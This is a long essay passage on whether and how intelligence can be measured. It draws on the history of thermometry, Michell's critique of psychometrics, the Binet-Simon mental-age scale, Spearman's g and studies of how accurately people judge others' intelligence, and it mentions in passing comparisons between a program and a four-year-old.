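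The definition came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who first proposed an absolute scale of temperature in 1848 and revised it over the next few years. He considered an ideal engine, with no friction or leaks, that takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. On his revised definition, the temperatures of the two bodies are in the same ratio as the two amounts of heat. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and passes on 300, the ratio of their temperatures is 4 to 3. This ratio is the same whatever substance the engine uses, so temperature no longer depended on a choice of fluid.

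Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists still had to connect Kelvin's definition to real instruments. They did this by another iteration, in which they assumed that a gas thermometer was nearly right, used its readings to work out how far the gas departs from ideal behaviour, and corrected the readings accordingly. The corrections were small, which gave people a reason, after the fact, to think that Regnault had chosen well.

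### What thermometry had

The early investigators had several instruments that worked in different ways and ranked nearly everything alike, so they could identify a bad one. Water contracts as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, so a water thermoscope ranks a bath at 1°C above one at 4°C. Mercury, alcohol and air all give the opposite ranking, so it is reasonable to conclude that the water thermoscope is wrong. Mental tests also tend to rank people alike, though they agree much less closely. But when a program names pictures better than a child and the child retells stories better, there is no large group of agreeing tests that could reveal which task is misleading.

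Investigators could also assume that each body had one temperature, so if two thermometers gave different readings for a bath, at least one of them was wrong. When two careful tests give different answers about who is smarter, they may instead be measuring different things. Thermometry once had a similar problem, because people commonly confused temperature with heat before Joseph Black's work in the eighteenth century. A full bath at 40°C gives off far more heat as it cools to room temperature than a cup of tea at 80°C does, although the tea is hotter. The question of which had more "warmth" had no clear answer until people separated the two quantities. If "smart" similarly covers both knowledge and learning, better tests alone will not show whether the child or the program is smarter.

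Regnault measured temperature without Kelvin's theory, which later explained what the numbers meant. Intelligence has no comparable theory yet, but that is no reason to stop trying to measure it. Some psychologists make this argument explicitly. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, describes researchers who concede that present psychological tests only rank people, but expect some to become properly quantitative, as thermoscopes became thermometers. One popular textbook on mental testing refers worried readers to the history of thermometry. Chang and Ann-Sophie Barwich have defended measuring sensations on the ground that it faces similar difficulties to measuring temperature.

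### Michell's objection

Kelvin remarked that knowledge which cannot be put into numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* records. The psychologist Joel Michell's *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the practical task of putting numbers on it. Michell thinks psychologists were so anxious to meet Kelvin's standard that they did the second and took the first for granted. They were helped by S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, which would include giving football players shirt numbers.

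The step matters because an attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee are four children, listed from most to least able. Is Ann's ability a larger multiple of Cal's than Ben's is of Dee's? If their abilities are 10, 8, 5 and 3, the answer is no, because 10/5 is less than 8/3. If they are 10, 6, 5 and 4, the answer is yes, because 10/5 is more than 6/4. Both sets of numbers give the same ranking, so if ability has only an order, the question has no answer.

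Averages raise the same problem. Two children who score 0 and 9 on a test average 4.5, while two who score 4 each average 4. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the ranks the same, but the averages become 1.5 and 2, so the second pair is now ahead. Anyone who compares averages is assuming that the gaps between scores mean something. Researchers routinely make this assumption with happiness and depression scores, as do people who average an AI system's scores over many tests.

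Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that psychologists have no evidence for this assumption and mostly do not notice that they make it. He concludes that "it is too early to claim that psychological tests measure anything". His critics reply that some modern statistical models do test it. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is r/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the person's ability to the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a chance of one half, and someone with three times that ability has a chance of three quarters. If real answers fit this pattern, ability seems to behave like a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological*, defend such models, saying that they use probabilities to deal with measurement error.

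Michell answers that test designers usually throw out questions that do not fit the model, so a good fit may show only that they chose the questions well. He also finds it suspicious that the numbers come entirely from people's errors. If researchers could remove every lucky guess and careless slip, each person would pass every question up to some level of difficulty and fail all the harder ones, and the results would give only a ranking. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets through a haze and finds that they vanish when the haze clears.

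I would not put as much weight on the second answer as Michell does.

Physicists can measure temperature from the random electrical noise in a resistor, and that method would also fail if the noise disappeared. But they have a theory that links the noise to temperature, and the results match those of other thermometers. Psychologists have neither to the same degree, so the comparison supports Michell's broader complaint that nobody has a theory of what would make one question require exactly twice the ability of another.

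Michell later argued that many psychological attributes could not be quantities even in principle. His main example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live, which lists abilities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which is larger. He says the same of mathematical ability, because hard questions require different skills from easy ones, not just more of the same skill.

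Larroulet Philippi replies that if independence is just this collection of abilities, it does not even have an order. One person may be able to climb stairs but not bathe alone, and another may be able to do the reverse. On Michell's account, neither is more independent, and they are not equally independent either. Researchers can avoid this result by treating independence as a separate attribute that helps to cause these abilities. Whether it is a quantity is then a working hypothesis, which gains or loses support as they build theories around it and test their predictions. Temperature came to be accepted as a quantity in this way, since no single experiment ever showed that it was one.

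This seems the best reply to Michell, but it commits researchers to a great deal of work. Larroulet Philippi says that for most human attributes, researchers do not yet have the detailed quantitative theories that would justify the hypothesis, and that merely proposing a quantity does not answer Michell.

"Smarter than a four-year-old" claims only an order, so Michell's objection to treating ranks as quantities does not apply to it, but the problem shown by the example of the stairs and the bath does. If a program and a child are each better at some tasks, ranking them overall requires assuming that a single ability underlies the performance of both. People had good reason to make a similar assumption about temperature long before Kelvin, because they rarely got different answers about which of two things was warmer, whether they judged by touch or used a thermometer filled with mercury,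 alcohol or air.

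## The Binet-Simon scale and the idea of mental age

The phrase "as smart as a four-year-old" has had one exact meaning since 1908, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a list of tasks for each age from three to thirteen. Someone had the mental level of a four-year-old if he passed about as many tasks as an ordinary child of four. Binet and Simon had only a loose idea of what intelligence was, but within a few years psychologists in many countries were using their scale.

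### A commission in Paris

In October 1904 the French education minister appointed a commission on schooling for children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. It decided that no child should enter a special class until an examination had shown that he could not benefit from ordinary teaching, but it did not specify how to conduct the examination.

In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English translation of their papers, Binet and Simon (1916) describe how doctors at the time diagnosed intellectual disability. Doctors sorted patients into idiots, imbeciles and morons, which were then medical terms for degrees of disability. An asylum physician complained that one child had arrived with four certificates, each giving a different diagnosis. The doctors defined an idiot's intelligence as little developed and an imbecile's as a little more so. Binet and Simon compared this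 to reporting the percentage of tall men in Paris without deciding what height counts as tall. The definitions could not settle a disagreement about a child because they came with no procedure for applying them.

In 1905 Binet and Simon called "intelligence" a vague and comprehensive word, and suggested that its core was judgement, or good sense. They reasoned that sharp senses could not be essential, because Helen Keller was blind and deaf but obviously intelligent. Nor was a good memory enough, because they knew a girl whose memory was much better than theirs but whom they classed as an imbecile. By 1908 they openly declined to define intelligence in full, which they thought was a fearfully complex problem.

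### How a task got its age

The 1908 scale has four tasks for children of four:

- Say whether you are a boy or a girl.
- Name a key, a penknife and a coin when the examiner holds them up.
- Repeat three digits, getting them right at least once in three attempts.
- Say which of two lines is longer, when one is 5 cm and the other 6 cm.

Binet and Simon tried out tasks on schoolchildren in Paris and assigned each task to the age at which most children could do it. One task was to put together a rectangular card that the examiner had cut in two diagonally. Only a third of four-year-olds managed it, but barely one in twelve five-year-olds failed, so it became a task for age five. They had earlier tried and dropped a ten-piece puzzle, because a child who happened to join the first few pieces correctly found the rest easy, whatever his age.

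Binet and Simon were surprised to find that children take from age four to age seven to progress from repeating three digits to repeating five, and that most children cannot recite the months in order until they are ten.

Anyone can assign tasks to ages in this way without defining intelligence, but the method cannot show that the tasks test intelligence. Children's height also increases with age, but it does not measure their intelligence. Binet and Simon used their rough idea of good sense to decide which tasks were worth trying.

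Binet and Simon then tested 203 children who were within two months of a birthday. Of these, 103 were at the level of their age, 44 were ahead and 56 were behind, and only 14 were out by as much as two years. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they had placed the tasks according to what Parisian children of each age could do, so the average was likely to come out about right. They also admitted in 1911 that they had chosen only children who were making normal progress at school, which would explain why so few were far ahead or behind. The order of the levels was better evidence. Among seventy children whose answers they checked, none failed the level for one age and then reached the level for a higher age.

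### Working out a mental age

Children can fail some easier tasks and still pass harder ones. Ten nine-year-olds together passed 44 out of 50 on the tasks for their own age and 36 out of 50 on the tasks for age ten, and different children failed different tasks. Binet and Simon therefore needed a rule for combining each child's results into a single level.

Under their 1911 rule, the examiner finds the highest age level at which the child passes every task, now known as the basal age, and adds a fifth of a year for each task passed above it. Suppose a girl of six passes all the tasks for age four. Of the tasks for age five, she can tell which of two boxes is heavier, copy a square and count four coins, but she cannot repeat a ten-syllable sentence or put the card together. Of the tasks for age six, she can only tell morning from evening. She has passed four tasks above her basal age, so her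 mental age is 4 + 4/5 = 4.8.

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. The girl's quotient is 4.8/6 = 0.8, or 80 on the later scale, which multiplies the result by 100. A year's delay therefore lowers the quotient more in a younger child. A four-year-old with a mental age of three has a quotient of 75, while a twelve-year-old with a mental age of eleven has one of about 92.

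The 1908 rule instead started from the highest age at which the child failed no more than one task, and added a whole year for every five tasks passed beyond that. Under this rule the same girl, with the same answers, has a mental age of 4 and a quotient of 67. Binet and Simon knew this could happen, and warned that any such rule was partly arbitrary and that phrases like "the intelligence of a child of seven" could mislead people who forgot this.

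The rule also sets, by convention, how much each task counts. Another six-year-old might get 4.8 by repeating the sentence, putting the card together, copying a diamond and saying what a fork is for. Each child passes tasks that the other fails, and they have the same mental age only because the rule counts every task above the basal age as a fifth of a year.

For this reason Binet and Simon said in 1905 that their scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence. It only ranked people, which Binet and Simon thought was good enough for practical purposes. Michell later accused psychologists of ignoring a similar distinction between ranking and measuring. Nobody had shown that the step from a mental age of 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 9 to 10, so a mental age of 4.8 may not be a quantity, even though it looks like one.

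### From teachers to tests

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) says that psychologists first valued the scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them, and that without this agreement they would have discarded it, as they had discarded reaction time. Binet and Simon made similar checks. When they asked a school for its brightest pupil, the child always did very well. They also tested fourteen pupils who were three years behind in their schoolwork, and all scored one to five years below their age.

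By 1955 psychologists trusted the test more than teachers' judgment. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a child with an IQ of 135 whose three teachers complain that he is stupid. If the examiner made no mistake, they say, psychologists accept the score and look for whatever is holding back the child's work or misleading his teachers. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the way thermometers replaced the sense of touch, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

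Binet and Simon had begun to correct experts in this way by 1908. One of them tested 25 children whom doctors had sent to asylums and hospitals in Paris. Three were at the normal level for their age and two were a year ahead. A doctor had described one of the normal children, a boy of seven, as "idiotic" and noted that he could not read or write. But ordinary children of seven could not yet read and write either. The scale was clearly right in this case, because the doctor had evidently never asked what ordinary children of that age can do.

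It is harder to say who is right about the child with the IQ of 135. One reason to side with the test, according to Binet and Simon, is that doing well at school also takes attention, persistence and a certain docility, which a child needs much less during half an hour alone with an adult. When Binet asked pupils to cross out certain letters in a printed text, the inattentive ones did reasonably well while he sat beside them but much worse when he left them among their classmates, so a teacher may well mistake a lazy child for a stupid one.

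A teacher who has watched a child for a year may also have noticed something real that a short test misses. To decide between the teacher and the test, we would want to know how the child does on other tests and how fast he learns when something interests him. People had comparable evidence when they chose the thermometer over the hand. How far we should overrule teachers' judgements depends on how accurate those judgements are, which psychologists have studied separately.

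### The general factor

The tests also gained support from a statistical finding by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. He proposed that every test draws on one general factor, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that test.

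If this is right, the correlation between any two tests should equal the correlation of the first with g multiplied by the correlation of the second with g. Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory correlate with g at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations with one another should then be:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
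| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.42 |

These numbers have a pattern that we can check without knowing g. If we split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs, we get the same answer however we split them. The products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024. With ten tests, ten numbers, one for each test, would account for all 45 correlations. Real scores fit the pattern only roughly, and later psychologists added further factors for groups of similar tests. But nothing in the tests' design guaranteed even a rough fit, so many psychologists concluded that the tests were measuring something real.

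Spearman's pattern does not prove that there is a single general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate scores that depended on many small, independent causes. Any two of his imaginary tests shared some of these causes, and the scores showed the pattern without a general factor. Scores on real tests might show it for the same reason.

The correlations make it easier to call one person smarter than another, whatever explains them. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, makes this argument by comparing intelligence with strength. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. Grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76. People find it useful to call someone strong without listing every muscle, and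 the post argues that "intelligent" is useful for the same reason. It accepts that some comparisons, such as Einstein with Beethoven, have no objective answer.

A correlation of 0.72 still leaves many cases like that. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one with the better mathematical score also has the better verbal score about 76 per cent of the time. In the other quarter or so of pairs, each person is ahead on one part. The correlation also describes only the people who took the tests. Even if nearly everyone who does well at arithmetic also follows stories well, we cannot assume that the two abilities go together in anything that is not a person.

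### Intelligence as what the tests test

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists how they defined intelligence. Lewis Terman, who had produced the main American version of Binet's scale, said it was the ability to think in abstract terms. Edward Thorndike described it as the power to give good responses from the point of view of truth. Others said it was the ability to learn, or to adapt to new situations. These definitions overlap but would not always pick out the same people. A mathematician who cannot cope with a change of timetable is intelligent by Terman's definition, but less so if intelligence is the ability to adapt.

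By then the tests had drawn public attention, because the American army had given them to recruits during the First World War. *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, a magazine article on them, noted that some psychologists defined intelligence as quick and effective adaptation, while others openly refused to define it. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Lippmann objected that an intelligence test is not like a ruler or a pair of scales, because people have learned to isolate length and weight from an object's other properties. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined asking a committee of sports experts to devise a one-hour test that would measure every man's athletic ability throughout his career.

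In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring argued instead, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that psychologists should start by defining measurable intelligence as the ability to score well on intelligence tests. In his best-known phrase, "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring called this operational definition narrow and said it should stand only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

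The definition was useful against one popular mistake. The army results suggested that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen, and people were alarmed to hear that they were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that in height they were a nation of twenty-year-olds, since people stop growing at about that age. Test scores stop rising at about fourteen, but adults go on gaining skill and knowledge. "Mental age" refers only to what the tests test, so the army results did not show that adults think like adolescents.

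But if intelligence is, as Boring defined it, what the tests test, then a test cannot be wrong about it. Binet and Simon tell of a four-year-old at a nursery school in Fontainebleau who would not speak to his teacher for two years. One day she left him alone with a cat, and he said good morning to it. After that he talked. Three of the four tasks for his age require speech, so he would have failed them before then. Most people would say that the test had missed what he could do. Taken strictly, Boring's definition implies that he became more intelligent when he started talking.

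Boring could still recognise some errors. If a child scores differently on two days because he was tired on one of them, that shows a lack of reliability. But under Boring's definition there can be no errors of validity, where a test gives the same wrong answer every time. Binet and Simon clearly believed in errors of this kind. They told the examiner to ask any child who solved their paper-folding problem at the first attempt whether he had seen it before. That question would be pointless if being intelligent just meant passing the test.

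It is also unclear which test the definition refers to. The rules of 1908 and 1911 give the six-year-old girl different mental ages, so if each defines intelligence, they define two different things. Boring answered that a good test combines many smaller ones, so that the special abilities cancel out and the score reflects a factor common to all the tests. This is reasonable, but it gives up the strict definition, because if intelligence is something that many tests have in common, any one of them may measure it badly.

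### What makes a test valid

Cronbach and Meehl did not want to require a definition in advance, but they still wanted it to be possible for a test to be wrong. To explain test scores, psychologists suppose that people have certain attributes, which Cronbach and Meehl called "constructs". A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. On this view, psychologists could say exactly what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws about it, so a full definition comes at the end of the research.

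They illustrate this with an imaginary investigator who tries out seven tests of intelligence. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities correlate with one another. Reaction time, dividing a line in half and telling two nearby touches apart do not correlate with the rest. He decides that intelligence is skill with words, and finds support for this when people with low scores express themselves poorly. Then he discovers that a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in mime, depends strongly on the same factor. He has to revise his idea of intelligence, but he never needed a final definition to continue his work.

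This seems a good description of how people find out what a test measures. Its weakness is that a construct can fit into the network because it correlates with the right things, even if the test doesn't respond to it. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made this objection in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They pointed out that height and weight correlate strongly, but nobody measures height with bathroom scales. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

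Their account is simpler and gives the right result for the silent boy, because his reluctance to talk, not a lack of intelligence, would have caused his low score. It also allows a test to be valid before anyone can prove it. A mercury thermometer responded to temperature in 1750, although nobody could yet say what temperature was. Cronbach and Meehl's network is better seen as a way to gather evidence that a test is valid than as an account of what validity is.

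By the stricter standard, it is doubtful that mental age measures any single attribute. Binet and Simon said that a child's result depends on his intelligence, what he has picked up at home, what he has learned at school and his vocabulary. In 1911 they removed several tasks for this reason, including reading, taking dictation and knowing one's own age, but they could not remove every such influence. If Thomson was right about overlapping abilities, even the "intelligence" in their list may not be a single cause. Mental age can still be useful for deciding which children need help, but two equal scores can have different causes, which matters a great deal when someone gives a child's test to a machine.

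### An adult with a mental age of four

The psychologist Louis Thurstone attacked the concept itself in *The Mental Age Concept* (1926). He pointed out that it has two definitions that give different results. A person's mental age could be the age at which the average child gets the same score, or the average age of the people who get that score.

The two definitions can give different mental ages for the same score. Suppose that the average six-year-old scores 18 on some test, and that an examiner tests equal numbers of children aged four, five and six. Two four-year-olds, eight five-year-olds and ten six-year-olds score exactly 18. A score of 18 then means a mental age of 6 under the first definition and 5.4, the average age of those twenty children, under the second. The second figure would rise if the examiner also tested seven-year-olds and some of them scored 18.

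The two definitions disagree much more for adults. Average scores stop rising in adolescence, so the average adult has a mental age of about fourteen by the first definition. By the second it could be forty, because most people who get the same score are adults. An adult who scores well above average has no mental age by the first definition, because no age group has an average score that high. Stern's quotient fails too, because an average forty-year-old would have a quotient of 14/40, or 35 when multiplied by 100. Thurstone recommended comparing people with others of their own age instead. Modern IQ scores do this, although psychologists still call them quotients.

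The first definition gives a clear answer at age four, when average scores are still rising quickly. An adult who does as well on the tests as the average four-year-old has a mental age of four, but he is not necessarily like a four-year-old in other ways. Binet and Simon warned in 1905 that a disabled fifteen-year-old who was only beginning to talk could not be completely likened to a normal child of three. Some of the people they saw had excellent musical memories or were good with machines.

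Experience accounts for part of the difference. Binet and Simon observed that a man of forty with a mental level of five could often name the days, the months, the colours, the coins and the playing cards, most of which ordinary children learn at eight or later. They also showed a picture to a boy of ten and a half whose mental level was seven. He only listed what was in it, as very young children do, but he listed ten things, while a three-year-old names a few.

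Binet and Simon also thought that disabled children made a different kind of mistake. Thirteen disabled children aged nine to twelve gave 43 absurd answers, while ten ordinary nine-year-olds gave four. This comparison does not establish this, because most of the disabled children probably had a lower mental age than the nine-year-olds, and younger children may give more absurd answers anyway. Binet and Simon would have needed to compare the disabled children with ordinary children of the same mental age.

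A child and an adult with the same mental age differ most clearly in how they are likely to develop. An ordinary four-year-old will probably have a mental age of about five in a year and about eight in four years, while an adult with a mental age of four will probably stay at about four. The adult may know far more than the child does now, but the child is learning much faster, and a single score doesn't show either difference.

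## How well people judge intelligence without a definition

Psychologists came to trust Binet's scale more than the teachers' opinions that had first supported it, but that doesn't show how good the teachers were. If people with neither a test nor a definition can still rank others' intelligence fairly well, then requiring a definition first is too strict, at least for judging people. To find out, researchers give one group of people an intelligence test, ask another group to rate how intelligent they seem, and correlate the ratings with the scores. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line.

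### Strangers

Carney, Colvin and Hall, in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, filmed pairs of American college students getting acquainted for five minutes. The students also took a 12-minute test whose scores agree closely with those of longer IQ tests. Then 334 judges each watched ten of the students, for between five seconds and the full five minutes, and placed each student's IQ in one of five ranges. The judges knew that the average IQ is 100, but they had no definition of intelligence to work from.

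The average judge's ratings correlated with the test at 0.22. To see what this is worth, suppose that a judge rates two people picked at random, and that ratings and scores both follow bell curves. If r is the correlation, the chance that the person with the higher score also gets the higher rating is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. For r = 0.22, the arcsine is 0.222, and dividing by π gives 0.071, so the chance is about 0.57. The judge ranks 57 pairs in a hundred correctly, while tossing a coin would get 50. Large differences are easier to see, but not by much. On the same assumptions, the judge would be right about 63 per cent of the time when the two people are 30 IQ points apart.

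This result may slightly understate the judges' skill, because college students probably differ less in intelligence than the public does, and a narrower range lowers the correlation. If the students' scores were spread two thirds as widely as the public's, equally skilled judges rating members of the public would achieve a correlation of about 0.32, which means correctly identifying the more intelligent person in about 60 of every 100 pairs.

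Judges did no better with more time. Those who saw five seconds reached 0.24, and those who saw all five minutes reached 0.21. Which part they saw mattered more. Clips from the first minute gave 0.11 and clips from the third gave 0.30, perhaps because the students were nervous at the start.

Other researchers have mostly found similar results. Borkenau and Liebler (1993), in *Convergence of stranger ratings of personality and intelligence with self-ratings, partner ratings*, showed strangers films of adults reading a weather report. The strangers' ratings of intelligence were related to the readers' test scores only if the film had sound. Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004), in *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, filmed 600 people in fifteen situations, such as telling a joke or solving a logical problem. They report that impressions of intelligence strongly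 predicted test scores, and that the way people read short sentences predicted them especially well.

In *Intelligence is an illusion*, 161 students at Oregon State University rated six others after meeting them face to face for five minutes. The correlation between their ratings and three intelligence tests was only 0.12. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.27, so the result could easily be chance, but it doesn't contradict the 0.22 from the films. Nalini Ambady, a psychologist known for her research on first impressions, told Harvard Magazine that people can pick up outer layers of personality such as warmth, but she thought it was still unclear whether they can judge intelligence.

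### Which cues judges use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the "lens model" to explain why judges succeed or fail. In this model, a judge must infer intelligence from cues such as clear speech or a confident look. A cue's validity is its correlation with the person's actual intelligence, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judge's rating. A judge does well by relying most on the most valid cues.

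If the cues vary independently of one another, and the judge picks up nothing else of value, the judge's accuracy is simple to calculate. Multiply each cue's validity by its utilisation and add up the results. Here is an invented case with two judges:

| Cue | Validity | Utilisation by judge A | Utilisation by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Choice of words | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
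| Good looks | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Judge A's accuracy is 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.30, and judge B's is 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.56. They saw the same people, but A relied too much on looks. Without sound, both would have only looks to go on, and neither could do much better than chance.

Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, applied the model to thirteen cues. Audible cues were much more closely related to measured intelligence than visible ones, and observers relied mostly on what they heard. But they were more accurate with sound alone than with sound and picture together, so the picture may have distracted them.

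Five of the cues together accounted for nearly half the variation in test scores, which corresponds to a correlation of almost 0.7. Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of judging others' traits and states*, give results for this experiment that correspond to much lower correlations for the judges, about 0.2 for a single judge and 0.3 for their averaged ratings. The comparison somewhat overstates the cues' advantage, because a formula fitted to known scores also fits some of the noise in them. Still, the speakers probably revealed a good deal more than the judges noticed.

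Averaging helped only a little because judges share many of their mistakes, and averaging does not remove shared mistakes. Suppose each judge's ratings correlate at 0.2 with the test, and any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.4 with each other. However many judges were added, their average rating would correlate with the test at no more than 0.2/√0.4, or about 0.32.

*Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* (Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr, 2014) describes a study in which people rated the intelligence of forty men and forty women from photographs of their faces. Male and female raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88. But for the women's faces, perceived intelligence was not associated with IQ and correlated at 0.90 with perceived attractiveness. Such close agreement could easily have led the raters to think they could see intelligence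 in the women's faces.

People do not seem to think they judge intelligence by looks. In *an investigation of self rated cues believed to influence the judgment*, 467 British participants rated knowledge as the most important sign of a stranger's intelligence and physical cues as the least important. Judgments made from photographs alone do not prove them wrong, since a photograph does not show what the stranger knows.

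Some people judge intelligence better than others. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, the correlation between a judge's ratings and scores on a reasoning test ranged from −0.44 to 0.46, with an average of 0.13. Each judge rated only thirty faces, so most of that range could be luck. Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, describes a stronger experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues, in which 198 people each watched fifty one-minute videos. Their accuracy varied more than luck would explain. More intelligent judges did better, and good judges relied on how clearly people spoke and on what they said.

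So someone who says they can "just tell" how intelligent people are may be better at judging it than the person who disagrees. But Heine and colleagues could identify the good judges only because they already had everyone's test scores.

### People who know each other

Acquaintances may not judge intelligence much better than strangers in an experiment do, even though they have had far more time to observe each other. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of 0.29 between measured intelligence and acquaintances' ratings, and 0.32 for self-ratings. Parents' accuracy is harder to assess, because each parent usually rates only one or two children and has their own idea of what is normal. A mother might be right that her son is quicker than her daughter but rate both too high.

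Teachers see many children of the same age attempt the same things. In 2012 Anna Südkamp, Johanna Kaiser and Jens Möller combined 75 studies and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and pupils' results on achievement tests. Achievement is easier to judge than intelligence, since teachers mark schoolwork every week. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nicole Machts and colleagues found a lower average correlation, 0.43, for teachers' judgements of cognitive abilities.

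*Predicting Intellectual Ability and Scholastic Outcomes with a Single Item* (2014) uses records of 157 children from two preschools in Berkeley, California. Psychologists followed the children from age three or four to age 32. For each child, three teachers each sorted a hundred cards by how well the cards described the child. The teachers had all worked with the child for at least five months. One card read "high intellectual capacity". For many of the children, teachers did the sorting at both three and four, with different teachers each time.

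The position of that one card correlated at 0.56 with the children's IQ at four, 0.69 with their IQ at eleven and 0.67 with their IQ at eighteen. The ratings agreed better with tests the children took years later than with the test they took at the time. Scores at age four are probably less dependable than later ones, because a small child may be shy, bored or hungry on the day, whereas the teachers had watched the children for months. The early test was still useful, because researchers could predict IQ at eleven better from the test and the rating together than from either alone.

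The table converts these correlations into the chance of ranking two random people correctly, using the same formula as before.

| Judges | Compared with | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger watching a film | IQ-type test | 0.22 | 57% |
| Acquaintances | Intelligence test | 0.29 | 59% |
| Teachers, average of many studies | Cognitive ability | 0.43 | 64% |
| Preschool teachers, averaged | IQ at age four | 0.56 | 69% |
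| Preschool teachers, averaged | IQ at age eleven | 0.69 | 74% |

The preschool teachers had advantages besides time. The figures average the opinions of at least three teachers, who had received training, discussed what each card meant, and practised on a child they all knew. They had no formal definition, but they had shared examples and a chance to notice when they were using the words differently.

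That last advantage may be important. Borkenau and colleagues found that their judges of personality disagreed mainly because they had seen different episodes or attached different meanings to the same behaviour. A definition might help with differences in meaning, but talking through a few examples might help just as much.

### What judges have in mind

In 1981 Robert Sternberg and colleagues published surveys of what Americans mean by "intelligent". They asked people at a railway station, in a supermarket and in a college library to list kinds of intelligent and unintelligent behaviour. They then asked other members of the public, and psychologists who studied intelligence, to rate these behaviours. The public's idea of intelligence had three main parts: practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem; verbal ability, such as speaking clearly; and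 social competence, such as admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments. The experts gave broadly similar ratings but put more weight on motivation and less on social competence.

A judge who gives someone a lower intelligence rating for being late may disagree with an IQ test without misjudging anything, because IQ tests don't measure punctuality.

Ulric Neisser had already suggested in *The Concept of Intelligence* (1979) that people can call someone intelligent without defining the word because they compare that person with a prototype, an imagined ideal of an intelligent person who is quick, well informed, articulate and sensible. Nobody has all the qualities of the prototype, and no single quality is essential. This resembles Wittgenstein's account of games, but it also explains how we can call one person smarter than another, since people can be more or less like the prototype.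 It is less helpful when each person is better in some respects, as when one is articulate but foolish and the other is sensible but slow.

Prototypes also vary between societies. In the 1960s Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and others gave Kpelle farmers in Liberia twenty familiar objects to sort, including foods, tools and clothes. Western psychologists regard grouping foods with foods and tools with tools as the more advanced answer. The farmers usually paired things that people use together, such as a knife and a potato. According to Glick, one farmer said a wise man would sort them this way. When the frustrated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, the farmer put the foods in one pile and the tools in another.

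The farmer could sort by category, but he thought it was a stupid way to sort. An examiner who recorded only his first answer would have misjudged what he could do. The mistake would have come from assuming that everyone shares the examiner's idea of a clever answer. A more precise definition of intelligence written by the same examiner would not have corrected it.

Elena Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues (2001) asked Luo villagers in Kenya how they describe able children. The villagers used four main terms: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect and consideration), *winjo* (understanding how to handle situations) and *paro* (initiative). Only *rieko* was related to children's results on Western-style tests. In another study of Luo children, Sternberg and colleagues found that those who knew more about herbal medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests. The sample was only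 85 children, but the result suggests that abilities which usually go together in one society may not do so in another. Families who expect a child to stay in the village may teach herbal medicine, while others push their children towards school.

A Luo grandmother and a schoolteacher might therefore rank two children in opposite orders, and each could be right about the quality she was judging. It would help if they said which quality they meant, but the word "*rieko*" or "*luoro*" would be enough, without a theory.

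### Checking judges and tests against something else

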